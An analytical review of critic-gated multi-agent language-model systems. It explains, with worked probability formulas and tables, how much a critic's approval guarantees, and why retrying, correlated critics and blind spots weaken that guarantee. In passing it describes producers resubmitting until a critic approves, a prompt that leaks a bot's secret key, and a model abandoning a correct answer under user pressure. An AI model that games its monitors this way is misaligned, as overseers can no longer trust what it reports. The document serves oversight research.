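# Verification by critic agents in multi-agent language-model systems: what approval guarantees

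## What a system that returns only approved outputs is

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code or opening a file, and reading the results. A multi-agent system sets several agents to work on one task. Many of these systems return whatever the last agent wrote. Some return an output only after other agents, which took no part in producing it, approve it against conditions written down before the work began. The agent that does the work is the producer, an agent that judges work it did not produce is a critic, and a system that returns only what its critics approve is a critic-gated system. Developers of such systems claim that approval makes an output more reliable and makes it easier to tell who is responsible for it, but how far this is true depends on what the approval consists of.

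### One request, three designs

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses a case study in which a company wants to match nine PDF invoices from three vendors (healthcare, telecommunications and cloud services) against the expense summary in its accounting software for the first quarter of 2025. The job is difficult because the same vendor may appear under two names, a payment may straddle two periods, and an invoice from March may be recorded as an expense in April. Mistakes also tend to go unnoticed. If a program fails to read the invoice numbers, it still produces a well-formed table with an empty column, and the matching step runs on that table without an error message.

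In the single-agent design, one agent calls tools in sequence to open the files, extract the figures and compare them, then writes the answer. Only that agent can catch an error, by rereading its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways developers can push it to do so by when they happen: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, and "completion gates" that reopen the work when the agent tries to finish. In each case the agent checks itself, so a completion gate is weaker than the gate in a critic-gated system, where work advances only if a critic accepts it.

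In the sub-agent design, a parent agent splits the job among sub-agents, perhaps one per vendor, and merges their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a system. A lead agent sends out sub-agents to search in parallel, reads their findings, decides whether to search further, and passes the result to another agent that adds citations. Anthropic also built a model-based judge that scores outputs for factual accuracy, but used it to evaluate the system during development. The post describes no step where the judge could block a user's answer.

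When the parent merges its sub-agents' work, it can detect a gap or an open contradiction, but it is much less likely to detect an assumption buried inside one sub-agent's work. In an example from Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, one sub-agent uses a fiscal year ending in December and another uses one ending in March, and each total looks fine alone. Yan (2025) had already made the general point in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In his example, two sub-agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., the other produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the parent has to combine them even though neither fits the task.

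The critic-gated design puts a critic between each producer and the next step. In the invoice session that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report, a critic that reviews code found that the extraction had missed the invoice numbers on the healthcare bills, the issue dates on the telecommunications bills and the dollar totals on the cloud bills. It sent each back, and the producers needed four attempts for the healthcare bills and two for each of the others. The matching step then matched eight of the nine invoices and labelled the ninth, for $425, as awaiting payment in the next period. A one-line test for blank fields would have caught all three faults, so the episode illustrates where the critic sits in the process but is weak evidence that the critic has to be a language model.

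### How the Team of Rivals system works

The authors all work at Isotopes AI, which runs the system for customers who use it for financial analysis. A planner picks a team for each request from the system's more than fifty specialised agents.

The planner also breaks the request into steps (eight for the invoices) and writes the acceptance criteria, the conditions that the output must meet. The system shows the user the plan and criteria, and does not start work until the user approves them. This is the user's only chance to correct a misreading of the question before anyone spends money on answering it.

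After approval, some producer agents write code and others run it in a separate execution layer. Their exchanges stay out of the planner's context, the text that the planner's model reads when it decides what to do. The raw data also stays in the execution layer, and agents see only column names, summaries and a few sample rows. This protects private data and keeps the context short, but it also means that a critic can't catch an error that doesn't show up in the summary.

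Critics review the work last, with one each for plans, code, charts and the finished output. Each judges the work against the declared criteria. The critics run on models from a different provider than the producers' models, on the reasoning that models with shared training would miss the same problems, though whether critics err independently is a separate question. When a critic accepts the work, the level above receives the result without the history of failed attempts. Rejected work goes back to the same team, which tries again under the same plan. The agents that write code start on cheap models and move to stronger ones after a rejection.

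The system escalates a case to a human in three situations. After repeated rejections, it sends the job back to the user for a new plan. It sends a breach of policy or security to the user immediately. If critics reject the same work for conflicting reasons, a person has to decide.

A system that returns a rejected draft when its retries run out is not critic-gated, however many critics it contains. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a system that marks a subtask as failed once its critics have used up a budget of two rounds. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proposes corrections for machining titanium rotor blades. Its critic escalates to a human when it cannot verify a recommendation,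 and a human also reviews accepted recommendations before they reach the machine.

### Why a veto and not a vote

Each critic in the Team of Rivals system can stop an output alone, even if every other agent approves it. Suppose three critics check the invoice reconciliation and only one knows enough accounting to see that a payment is recorded in the wrong quarter. Under majority voting, the other two would outvote it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compare their critics to auditors, each of whom can halt a release over a different violation. They also mention accountability problems with voting, presumably that no one in particular is responsible for a committee's verdict.

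The atomistic-simulation framework instead has its critics vote. Two copies of GPT-5 read the same record, and each votes "pass", "concern", "reject" or "malicious". The system combines the votes into a verdict, using a threshold for the share of "concern" votes. Voting makes some sense there because the two critics are interchangeable and a second opinion mostly reduces noise. It makes little sense between a chart critic and a code critic, because the chart critic does not assess whether the code joined the right tables.

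Adding a critic with a veto can never increase the share of outputs that get through, whether correct or wrong, and a single over-strict critic can stall the whole system. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues concede that they could not measure how often their critics reject valid work, but suggest that retries correct the problem because later attempts converge towards approval. This argument is weak because a producer can also get approval by changing a correct answer to a wrong one that satisfies a mistaken critic.

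In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), the verifier reports a failure as a reproducible counterexample, which the producer may reject if it contradicts the specification. In one run, the producer correctly replied that the verifier's tests were broken and left its code unchanged.

### Three features, and what each should prevent

A system is critic-gated if the critic is separate from the producer, someone fixed the criteria in advance, and the system releases nothing without approval. Many systems meet only one or two of these conditions.

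A separate critic is meant to stop an agent from approving its own work. In a post on building applications over several hours, an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human would call it mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a producer self-critical. Separation alone was not enough, because before tuning, the evaluator would find real faults, dismiss them as minor, and approve the work anyway.

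Separation also varies in degree. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a critic that reviews scholarly drafts without access to the source material. It has to judge each draft as written, and cannot excuse a muddled passage because the sources support it. But it also cannot check the draft's claims against those sources. It sends back any draft that scores below a threshold, typically 85 out of 100.

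Fixing the criteria in advance should stop them from drifting towards whatever the producer made. Sion and April propose a "verification contract", a document that a human approves before any code exists and that lists what the software must demonstrate before release, so that the producer cannot shape the claims afterwards. Anthropic's application builder has a similar but less strict step, in which the producer and the evaluator negotiate what "done" will mean before each stretch of work. One stretch, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores broader qualities such as functionality and code quality, and the work fails if any score falls below its threshold. The producer helps set the criteria in Anthropic's system, whereas the Team of Rivals design gives that job to a planner and the sign-off to the user.

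A criterion helps only if a critic can apply it. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) limits criteria to questions that a human auditor could settle from the record alone, such as whether a response cites the regulation it applies. Somebody would have to break a broader question, such as whether the response complies with all relevant rules of the US securities regulator, into smaller ones first. For the invoices, "every record has a number, a date and an amount in dollars" would meet this standard, but "the reconciliation is accurate", which is what the company wants to know, would not.

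The rule that nothing leaves without approval is meant to stop anyone from ignoring a critic's findings. Cognition's current system has no such rule. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that a reviewing agent finds two bugs on average in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. But Devin, the producer, uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to filter those findings. Yan defends the filter as a way to avoid endless loops and work that nobody asked for, which are real problems. With the filter, however, the producer makes the final decision within the loop, and the reviewer only advises.

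### Two analogies to test

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues justify the design by comparing it with human institutions. They call the principles behind this comparison "not metaphors but mechanisms", but it is safer to treat them as hypotheses.

The first comparison is with the independent audit. Companies do not let accountants certify their own reports, so a writer of code should not certify its own code. If the comparison holds, a judge who did not do the work should catch errors that its author misses. Sion and April tested something close to this on three small software services into which they or other models had planted 46 faults. A verifier that used the same model as the producer, but did not see the producer's conversation or tests, detected 95.4% of the faults on average, against 85.1% for the producer's own tests. Both caught most of the faults equally often, but the verifier did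 better on eleven of the twelve faults where they differed. A verifier from another provider did no better than the producer's own tests. Because the study used only one pair of models, we can't tell whether this was due to the change of provider or to that model being weaker at the task. The results support giving the verifier a fresh context, but they don't support switching providers, which the Team of Rivals design relies on. In Yan's experience too, review worked best when the coding and reviewing agents shared no context beforehand, even when both used the same model.

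An audit also requires the second reader to be independent of the producer. Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for software verification. Technical independence concerns the critic's context and model. Managerial independence means that the producer's side does not start, configure or stop the critic. Incentive independence means that the critic gains nothing from the producer's success. The Team of Rivals critics have technical independence, but the same planner selects the writers and the critics for each job, so their managerial independence is partial at best.

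The other comparison comes from the psychologist James Reason, who pictured safety as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Applied to agents, the hypothesis is that several mediocre critics make a good barrier provided they miss different errors. That condition is essential, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the independence of their layers an approximation they adopted for convenience.

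Two critics protect against the same error only if both check for it. The code critic and the chart critic look for entirely different faults, which the paper presents as a strength. The chart critic is therefore no second defence against a wrong calculation, and only the code critic and the final output critic protect against that error.

### Counting a critic's errors

In a hypothetical example, a producer makes 100 outputs, 70 of them correct, and a critic judges each output once.

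| | Critic approves | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that the critic approves, here 6 of 30, or 20%. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it approves, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The user sees only the approved outputs. Precision is the share of those that are correct, here 63 of 69, or about 91%. Coverage is the share of requests that get an output, here 69%. The critic reduces the number of answers the user gets from 100, of which 70 are correct, to 69, of which 63 are correct, and leaves 31 requests that need another attempt or a human.

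Precision depends on the producer as well as the critic. If the same critic, with the same α and β, checks a producer that is right only 30 times in 100, it approves 27 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 66%. A developer who reports only that "the critic catches 80% of errors" therefore leaves out most of what a user needs to know.

Measuring both rates is difficult because someone has to know which outputs were correct. Sion and April knew this, and every final program in their main study was correct, so they could measure the true-accept rate but not the false-accept rate. The gate with the fullest set of checks blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of the blocks came from a defect in the researchers' own testing software, but the gate still blocked 8 of 15 after they repaired it. Excluding every test that wrongly failed a known-good reference program reduced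 the number to 2, but a company with new software has no such reference.

### Three senses of "guarantee"

Writers on these systems use the language of assurance for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that review improves results on average. Zhang and colleagues found that review by a separate critic raised the share of tasks solved on a set of command-line problems by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, averaged over seven models. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't limit how many of the next hundred outputs could be wrong, and the share of tasks solved fell for some combinations of model and review design.

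A bound on the error rate, such as "at most 5% of approved outputs are wrong", is more informative. It usually comes with a stated level of confidence and is derived from assumptions, for instance that future requests resemble the ones used to calibrate the critic. If the company's new vendor sends invoices in a format that is new to the critic, that assumption may fail, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed. Even when the bound holds, it applies to approved outputs as a group and doesn't show whether a particular invoice report is wrong.

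A proof applies to an individual output. A sound checker, such as a program that checks a formal mathematical proof line by line, never accepts an output that violates the formal statement it checks. But that statement may omit something people need. For example, a program can prove that the matched amounts add up to the total even if the payments are matched to the wrong invoices. Sion and April call the difference between what people need and what is specified the requirement gap. They leave it to human judgement because verification against the specification cannot close it.

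Approval by a language-model critic is none of these by itself. When the critic in *MECA* (2026), a system of agents that constructs mathematical conjectures, accepts a component, the system issues an "acceptance receipt" that records the exact version examined, the cases tested and the critic's decision. The documentation states that the receipt is not a formal proof certificate. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues promise the user outputs that survived scrutiny from critics that did not produce them. That promise describes a procedure, so the system can keep it and still return a wrong reconciliation.

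## Theory: what an approval is worth when critics err independently

How much an approval should raise a user's confidence depends on the critic's false-accept rate α, its true-accept rate β, and the producer's success rate p, which is the share of its outputs that are correct. With one critic, these rates determine the exact probability that an approved output is correct, provided α and β are measured on this producer's outputs. With several critics, the simple formulas also require the critics to err independently, so that a wrong output that one critic has approved is no more likely than any other wrong output to be approved by the next.

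### One gate

A share pβ of all outputs are correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)α are wrong and approved. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the same 91% precision found in the earlier example of 100 outputs, where p = 0.7, α = 0.2 and β = 0.9. The denominator is the coverage of a single attempt.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones. Before review, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Among approved outputs, they are 63 to 6, or 10.5. Approval multiplies the odds by 4.5, which is β/α. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, builds a general theory of reliable problem-solving on this multiplication.

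The multiplier does not depend on the producer. If a producer is right 95% of the time, 98.8% of the outputs that the same critic approves are correct. If α equals β, an approval carries no information, however many outputs the critic rejects. Catching more errors usually raises the multiplier more than approving more correct work does. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 increases the multiplier from 4.5 to 5, while lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles it to 9.

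### Several gates

Suppose that an output must pass all k critics. If they err independently, a wrong output passes with probability α^k and a correct one with probability β^k, so passing multiplies the odds that the output is correct by (β/α)^k. When the critics differ in quality, this factor is the product of their individual ratios. Aksu works through a case with p = 0.55, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, where each approval multiplies the odds by 4. The last column below gives the probability that a correct output passes all k critics, which is 0.8^k.

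| Gates | Precision of approved outputs | Correct outputs that pass every gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 83.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 64% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 51% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 99.92% | 33% |

After the first gate or two, each further gate cuts the remaining error to about a quarter, so the number of gates needed grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks. Aksu estimates that majority voting among copies of the same producer would need about 1,400 samples to match five gates, which take a few dozen calls for generating and checking. The 1,400 comes from a loose bound, and about 950 samples would be enough, but that is still far more than a few dozen. The comparison assumes that the critic approves right answers four times as often as wrong ones, on tasks where the producer is right only slightly more than half the time.

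*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) applies the same calculation to the errors that get through, and also tracks false rejections. If each critic approves a wrong output with probability α = 0.2 and a correct one with probability β = 0.9, requiring approval from four independent critics lets through 0.16% of wrong outputs but rejects 34% of correct ones.

Gates matter most in long tasks. If a result is correct only when every step is correct, and the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply. Eight steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a correct result only 43% of the time. One gate per step (α = 0.2, β = 0.9, with rejected steps redone until approved) raises this to 82%, and two gates per step raise it to 96%.

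Aksu also proves that critics that all read the same evidence cannot together decide better than the best possible reader of that evidence. So if the data summaries in the Team of Rivals system hide an error, no number of critics will catch it.

The other limit is that developers measure α on a producer's ordinary mistakes. If a producer searches for whatever the critic will accept, the rate that matters is the critic's worst-case false-accept rate, and if that reaches β, the gate is worthless. Aksu has trained systems and natural selection in mind, but a producer that reads a critic's objections and resubmits is doing a milder version of this, so α may well be higher on a third draft than on a first. A sound proof checker does not have this weakness, because it rejects every invalid proof no matter how the producer arrived at it.

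### Retrying is not the same as withholding

After a rejection, a system can withhold the output or ask the producer for another. If every task has the same p and each attempt is a fresh draw, retrying does not change the precision of approved outputs. Each round approves a share q = pβ + (1 − p)α of outputs, so coverage after T rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^T. But tasks are not equally hard, so the two policies give different precision.

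In a hypothetical example, half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. The critic has α = 0.2 and β = 0.9 on both kinds of task. Without a critic, 50% of outputs are correct.

Suppose 100 of 200 tasks are easy and 100 are hard. On the first attempt, the critic approves 83 outputs for the easy tasks, 81 of them correct, and 27 for the hard tasks, 9 of them correct. A system that withholds the rest returns 110 outputs, 90 of them correct, so its precision is 81.8% and its coverage is 55%.

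A system that retries until approval returns an answer for all 200 tasks. Its answers are correct on 97.6% of the easy tasks but only a third of the hard ones, where the producer keeps writing wrong answers until the critic approves one. Overall precision falls to 65.5%.

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (withhold) | 55.0% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 73.1% |
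| 5 | 89.6% | 69.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 65.5% |

Outputs that pass on the second attempt are correct 60% of the time, and those that pass on the third are correct 42.5% of the time, which is below the producer's average without a critic. A rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so approval after two rejections deserves less trust than approval on the first attempt, even though the critic applied the same standard.

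In general, if α and β are fixed and β exceeds α, retrying until approval never gives higher precision than withholding after one rejection, and it gives lower precision whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Withholding drops mostly hard tasks (73 of the 90 rejected here), while retrying returns an answer for every task. The Team of Rivals system retries and then escalates after repeated rejections, so it falls somewhere in the middle of the table. A developer who reports the critic's first-attempt precision for such a system will overstate the reliability of what users receive.

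### Evidence from repeated attempts at programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They treated the few tests that come with each exercise as the critic, then used much larger test suites for the same exercises to check which approved programs were correct. In this set-up the critic never rejects a correct program, so only its false approvals matter.

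Among programs that passed the small test suites, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The share of approved programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts because, as in the example above, most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model.

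For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues summarise HumanEval as 58% easy exercises, which the model solves with probability p = 0.87, and 42% hard ones, with p = 0.13. Their critic approves every correct solution (β = 1) and a quarter of incorrect ones (α = 0.25). By Bayes' rule, 56% of solutions are correct with no critic. If rejected solutions are withheld, 84% of the remaining ones are correct. If the model instead retries each exercise until the critic approves, 72% are correct.

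They also scored each policy by giving one point for a correct program and subtracting a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. False approvals rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for this.

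These models and exercises are old now, and the critic was a set of human-written tests, not a language model. The specific limits on attempts should not guide anyone building a system today. But the mechanism applies to newer models too, because it requires only a critic that sometimes approves wrong work and some tasks that the producer usually gets wrong.

This distinction is partly missing from later theory. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define "verifier gain" as the critic's precision minus the producer's accuracy, and state that accuracy converges to that precision with unlimited retries. This convergence holds when tasks are equally hard. In the made-up example, verifier gain would be 31.8 percentage points, but retrying until approval raises accuracy by 15.5.

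Lu and colleagues tested their measure on 144 pairings of small models, with up to ten attempts per problem. It correlated with the real improvement, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. The correlation shows that the measure ranks pairings well, but not that it predicts the size of the improvement, because a measure that was always double the true improvement would also correlate perfectly. Their system also returned the last attempt when the critic had rejected all ten, so it was not critic-gated.

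Han (2026) takes the same step in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, treating the precision of surviving answers as the end-to-end accuracy of a loop that retries. His main subject is correlation between critics' verdicts, which changes the Odds Law far more.

### A panel that votes, with regeneration

Instead of giving every critic a veto, a system can require a minimum number of approvals. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) study a panel of n identical checkers, each a separate run of the same model with the same prompt. If at least k approve a draft, the system returns it. Otherwise the producer writes a new draft from scratch, without seeing any objections, and the panel votes again.

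Let b be the share of bad drafts, a_g the chance that one checker approves a good draft, and a_b the chance that it approves a bad one. In the terms used so far, b is 1 − p, a_g is a single checker's β, and a_b is its α. The chance that a good draft passes the panel comes from the binomial distribution:

P_g = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) · a_g^i · (1 − a_g)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. P_b is the same sum with a_b in place of a_g. The failure rate, meaning the share of returned outputs that are bad, is then Bayes' rule with the whole panel as one gate:

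failure rate = b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g)

If one check costs c times as much as one draft, each round costs 1 + nc, and the average cost of a returned output is

cost = (1 + nc) / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g)

in multiples of the cost of one unchecked draft. Given estimates of the four inputs, a developer can try every n and k and pick the cheapest pair that meets a target failure rate.

Watts and Sokol propose two ways to estimate the inputs. Estimator 1 puts the average approval rates into the formulas as they stand. For Estimator 2, the checkers judge each draft in a sample 50 times, which gives a separate approval rate for every draft. The estimator then computes each draft's chance of passing the panel and adds up these chances.

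The difference matters because separate runs of a model are independent only for a given draft. Suppose checkers never approve half of the bad drafts and approve the other half 40% of the time. The average approval rate is 20%, so Estimator 1 would give a 10% chance that a bad draft gets at least three approvals out of six. The true figure is 23%, all from the half that checkers sometimes approve. Estimator 1 therefore tends to underestimate how often bad drafts pass.

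### The two experiments

Both experiments used small models that were already old when the paper appeared. In the first, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive value of p for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. It almost always found the correct answer, 7. A scripted user then objected that the answer was 5, and the model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's objection.

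In the second experiment, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5-turbo had an employee access key that it was supposed to keep secret. One attack prompt made it reveal something about the key in 11 of 50 trials. GPT-3.5-turbo checkers reasoned about each exchange, and another run of the model turned their reasoning into a yes or no. In each experiment, the researchers ran six checkers per draft until the panel had approved 1,000 drafts.

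| | Maths problem | Access key |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts in the initial sample | 62% | 22% |
| One checker approves a good draft | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| One checker approves a bad draft | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Failure rate predicted by Estimator 1 | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted by Estimator 2 | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Observed failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The maths outputs cost 6.6 times as much as unchecked ones. For the access key the cost formula gives about 11 times.

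The paper describes the panel's rule as four approvals out of six (n = 6, k = 4), for which its formula predicts failure rates of 3.7% and 0.35%. The printed predictions and the observations instead fit three approvals out of six. The experiments probably used the rule from an earlier preprint with the same title (Watts and Sokol, 2024), where k was the number of disapprovals that triggered a new draft. Under that rule, with k = 4, a draft passes with at least three approvals out of six.

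The slip also shows how much the threshold matters. On Estimator 1, requiring four approvals instead of three for the maths problem would cut failures from 15.5% to 3.7% and raise the cost multiple from about 6.5 to about 8.8. Giving all six checkers a veto would cut failures to about 0.08% but raise the multiple to 48, because the panel would reject 85% of correct answers. When the checkers are interchangeable and each is wrong fairly often, a threshold short of unanimity gives most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

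The starting share of bad drafts in the access-key run also needs correcting, from 22% to 14.8%. The panel rejected 137 drafts, one of them wrongly, and approved 32 bad ones, so 168 of the 1,137 drafts were bad. Review reduced this share to 3.2%. The panel let through 19% of bad drafts, compared with the 8% implied by Estimator 1. With 14.8% of drafts bad, Estimator 1 predicts a failure rate of 1.4% and Estimator 2 about 2.6%. Only Estimator 2's prediction falls within the 95% confidence interval for the observed 3.2% (2.3% to 4.5%).

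Each experiment repeated a single prompt, so the task was equally difficult for every draft. This removes the difference between retrying and withholding, which would reappear in a system that handles varied requests. Watts and Sokol call the study a proof of concept and tell anyone with a high-stakes use to run their own tests.

### When more checkers keep helping

Watts and Sokol calculate from the fitted curves that failures could fall to one in a trillion. This would cost 50 times as much as an unchecked output for the maths problem and 41 times as much for the access key under Estimator 1, or 109 and 160 times as much under Estimator 2. They support the trend with a proof that the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, provided the output that checkers approve most often is a good one.

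For example, suppose checkers approve the best good output 90% of the time and no bad output more than 60% of the time, and an output passes if at least 75% of the panel approves it. With 20 checkers, the good output passes 99% of the time and a bad one at most 13% of the time. With 100 checkers, the good output passes almost always and a bad one at most about 0.1% of the time. The computation per round grows in proportion to the number of checkers, while a bad output's chance of passing shrinks exponentially. Individual checkers can therefore be poor, as long as they approve some good output more often than any bad one.

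If checkers approve some bad output 95% of the time, the same logic works against the user. The bad output is more likely than the good one to pass any threshold the good one can pass, and a larger panel only makes its approval more certain.

The condition also does not constrain how often the producer writes the favoured output. The printed proof leaves this frequency out of its formula for the computation required. Including it preserves the exponential trend but divides the result by the frequency, so if the favoured output appears once in 10,000 drafts, the computation required could be up to 10,000 times greater. This hardly matters for an answer to a maths problem, but for a long report, where no two drafts are the same, it could make the guarantee impractical.

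Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully confirm the condition when the number of possible outputs is so large. Their samples of 50 and 100 drafts are far too small to do so. Suppose that one access-key draft in 1,000 leaks the key in a way that checkers approve as readily as a proper refusal. A sample of 50 drafts would include no such leak 95% of the time, and Estimator 2 would still predict one failure in a trillion. The true failure rate would level off at about one in 800, however many checkers the developer added.

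## Theory: what changes when critics share the producer's blind spots

The simple formulas for several gates assume that critics err independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about N-version programming, a software engineering technique, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In this technique, several people write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system returns the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

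### Separate programmers, shared failures

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

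Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent at those rates, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The shared faults came from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

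Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, without the disciplined process the method requires, and that their own experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same difficult input, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. Their best evidence was a replication led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics took part in this replication, which used 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the results were again inconsistent with independent failures.

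Another objection is that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the system could have noticed the disagreement. They replied that a flight computer with no answer has still failed. The objection matters more for critic-gated systems than it did for aircraft, because a system that can hand the case to a human loses much less when it has no answer.

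Redundancy also helped a great deal even though the versions did not fail independently. On average, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one in a million, so calculating reliability as if versions were independent can greatly overstate it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a later analysis by the software researcher Les Hatton, which also concluded that dependent versions can be worth having.

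### What gets past the first gate

Han applies this lesson to gates. He gives each wrong output its own chance α of approval, as Watts and Sokol's Estimator 2 does, instead of using one false-accept rate for all wrong outputs. He treats separate verdicts on the same output as independent.

Suppose a critic judges 100 wrong outputs. It approves each of the first 50 with probability 10% and each of the other 50, which are more convincing, with probability 50%, so its average false-accept rate is 30%. About 30 outputs pass the first gate, and about 25 of those are from the more convincing group. When the same critic judges the survivors again, it approves 43% of them, and at a third gate 48%. The rate rises, even though the critic is no more lenient, because the earlier gates removed most of the errors it detects easily.

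The general formula follows from the same reasoning. A wrong output with approval chance α passes k gates with probability α^k. The share of all wrong outputs that pass is the average of α^k over the producer's errors, which is called the k-th moment of α:

m_k = E[α^k]

If the critic approves every correct output, Bayes' rule gives

precision after k gates = p / (p + (1 − p)·m_k)

The independence formula replaces m_k, the average of α^k, with the kth power of the average α. The average of the powers is never smaller than the power of the average, so for repeated gates of this kind, assuming independence can only overstate precision. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also replaces powers with moments, in a general theory of what agent systems cost to run.

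The verdict correlation, ρ_v, measures how strongly two verdicts on the same wrong output agree. The chance that both approve is m_2, so

ρ_v = (m_2 − m_1²) / (m_1·(1 − m_1))

The value of ρ_v is 0 if every wrong output has the same α. It is 1 if the critic always approves some wrong outputs and always rejects the others, in which case a second verdict repeats the first. In the example with 100 outputs, m_2 is 0.13 and ρ_v is about 0.19.

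To calculate results for many gates, Han assumes that α follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average α is a/(a + b), and ρ_v is 1/(a + b + 1). In his main example, half the producer's outputs are correct, and the average α and ρ_v are both 0.3, so a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. Gate j then approves a fraction (a + j − 1)/(a + b + j − 1) of the wrong outputs that reach it.

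| Gate | Share of remaining wrong outputs it approves | Precision | Precision if gates were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The two calculations agree at the first gate because a single gate has no other gate to correlate with. The true failure rate is about 20 times the independence estimate after five gates and about 3,000 times after ten. Reaching 99.9% precision would take six gates under the independence formula, but it actually takes about 65. When the number of gates k is already large, the failure rate in this model shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), so doubling k only cuts it to about a third.

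The second row also roughly shows how much independence helps. A repeat of the same critic lets through 51% of the remaining errors. An unrelated critic that approved half of all wrong outputs would be poor on its own, but slightly better as a second gate than the repeat. Han therefore recommends changing the model family, the type of check or the evidence the critic sees, rather than adding more gates of the same kind. However, his model does not calculate the benefit of such a change, because it treats all gates as interchangeable. A critic from a different family needs its own α for each output, and the benefit depends on how the two critics' α values vary together.

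### The ceiling

Suppose that a critic approves some errors every time. These are blind spots in the strictest sense, and no number of repeated gates will remove them. If they make up a share w of the producer's wrong outputs, then m_k can never fall below w, and precision can never exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)·w)

With p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. A single gate with an α of 0.1 on every error would improve the odds as much as an infinite series of these gates.

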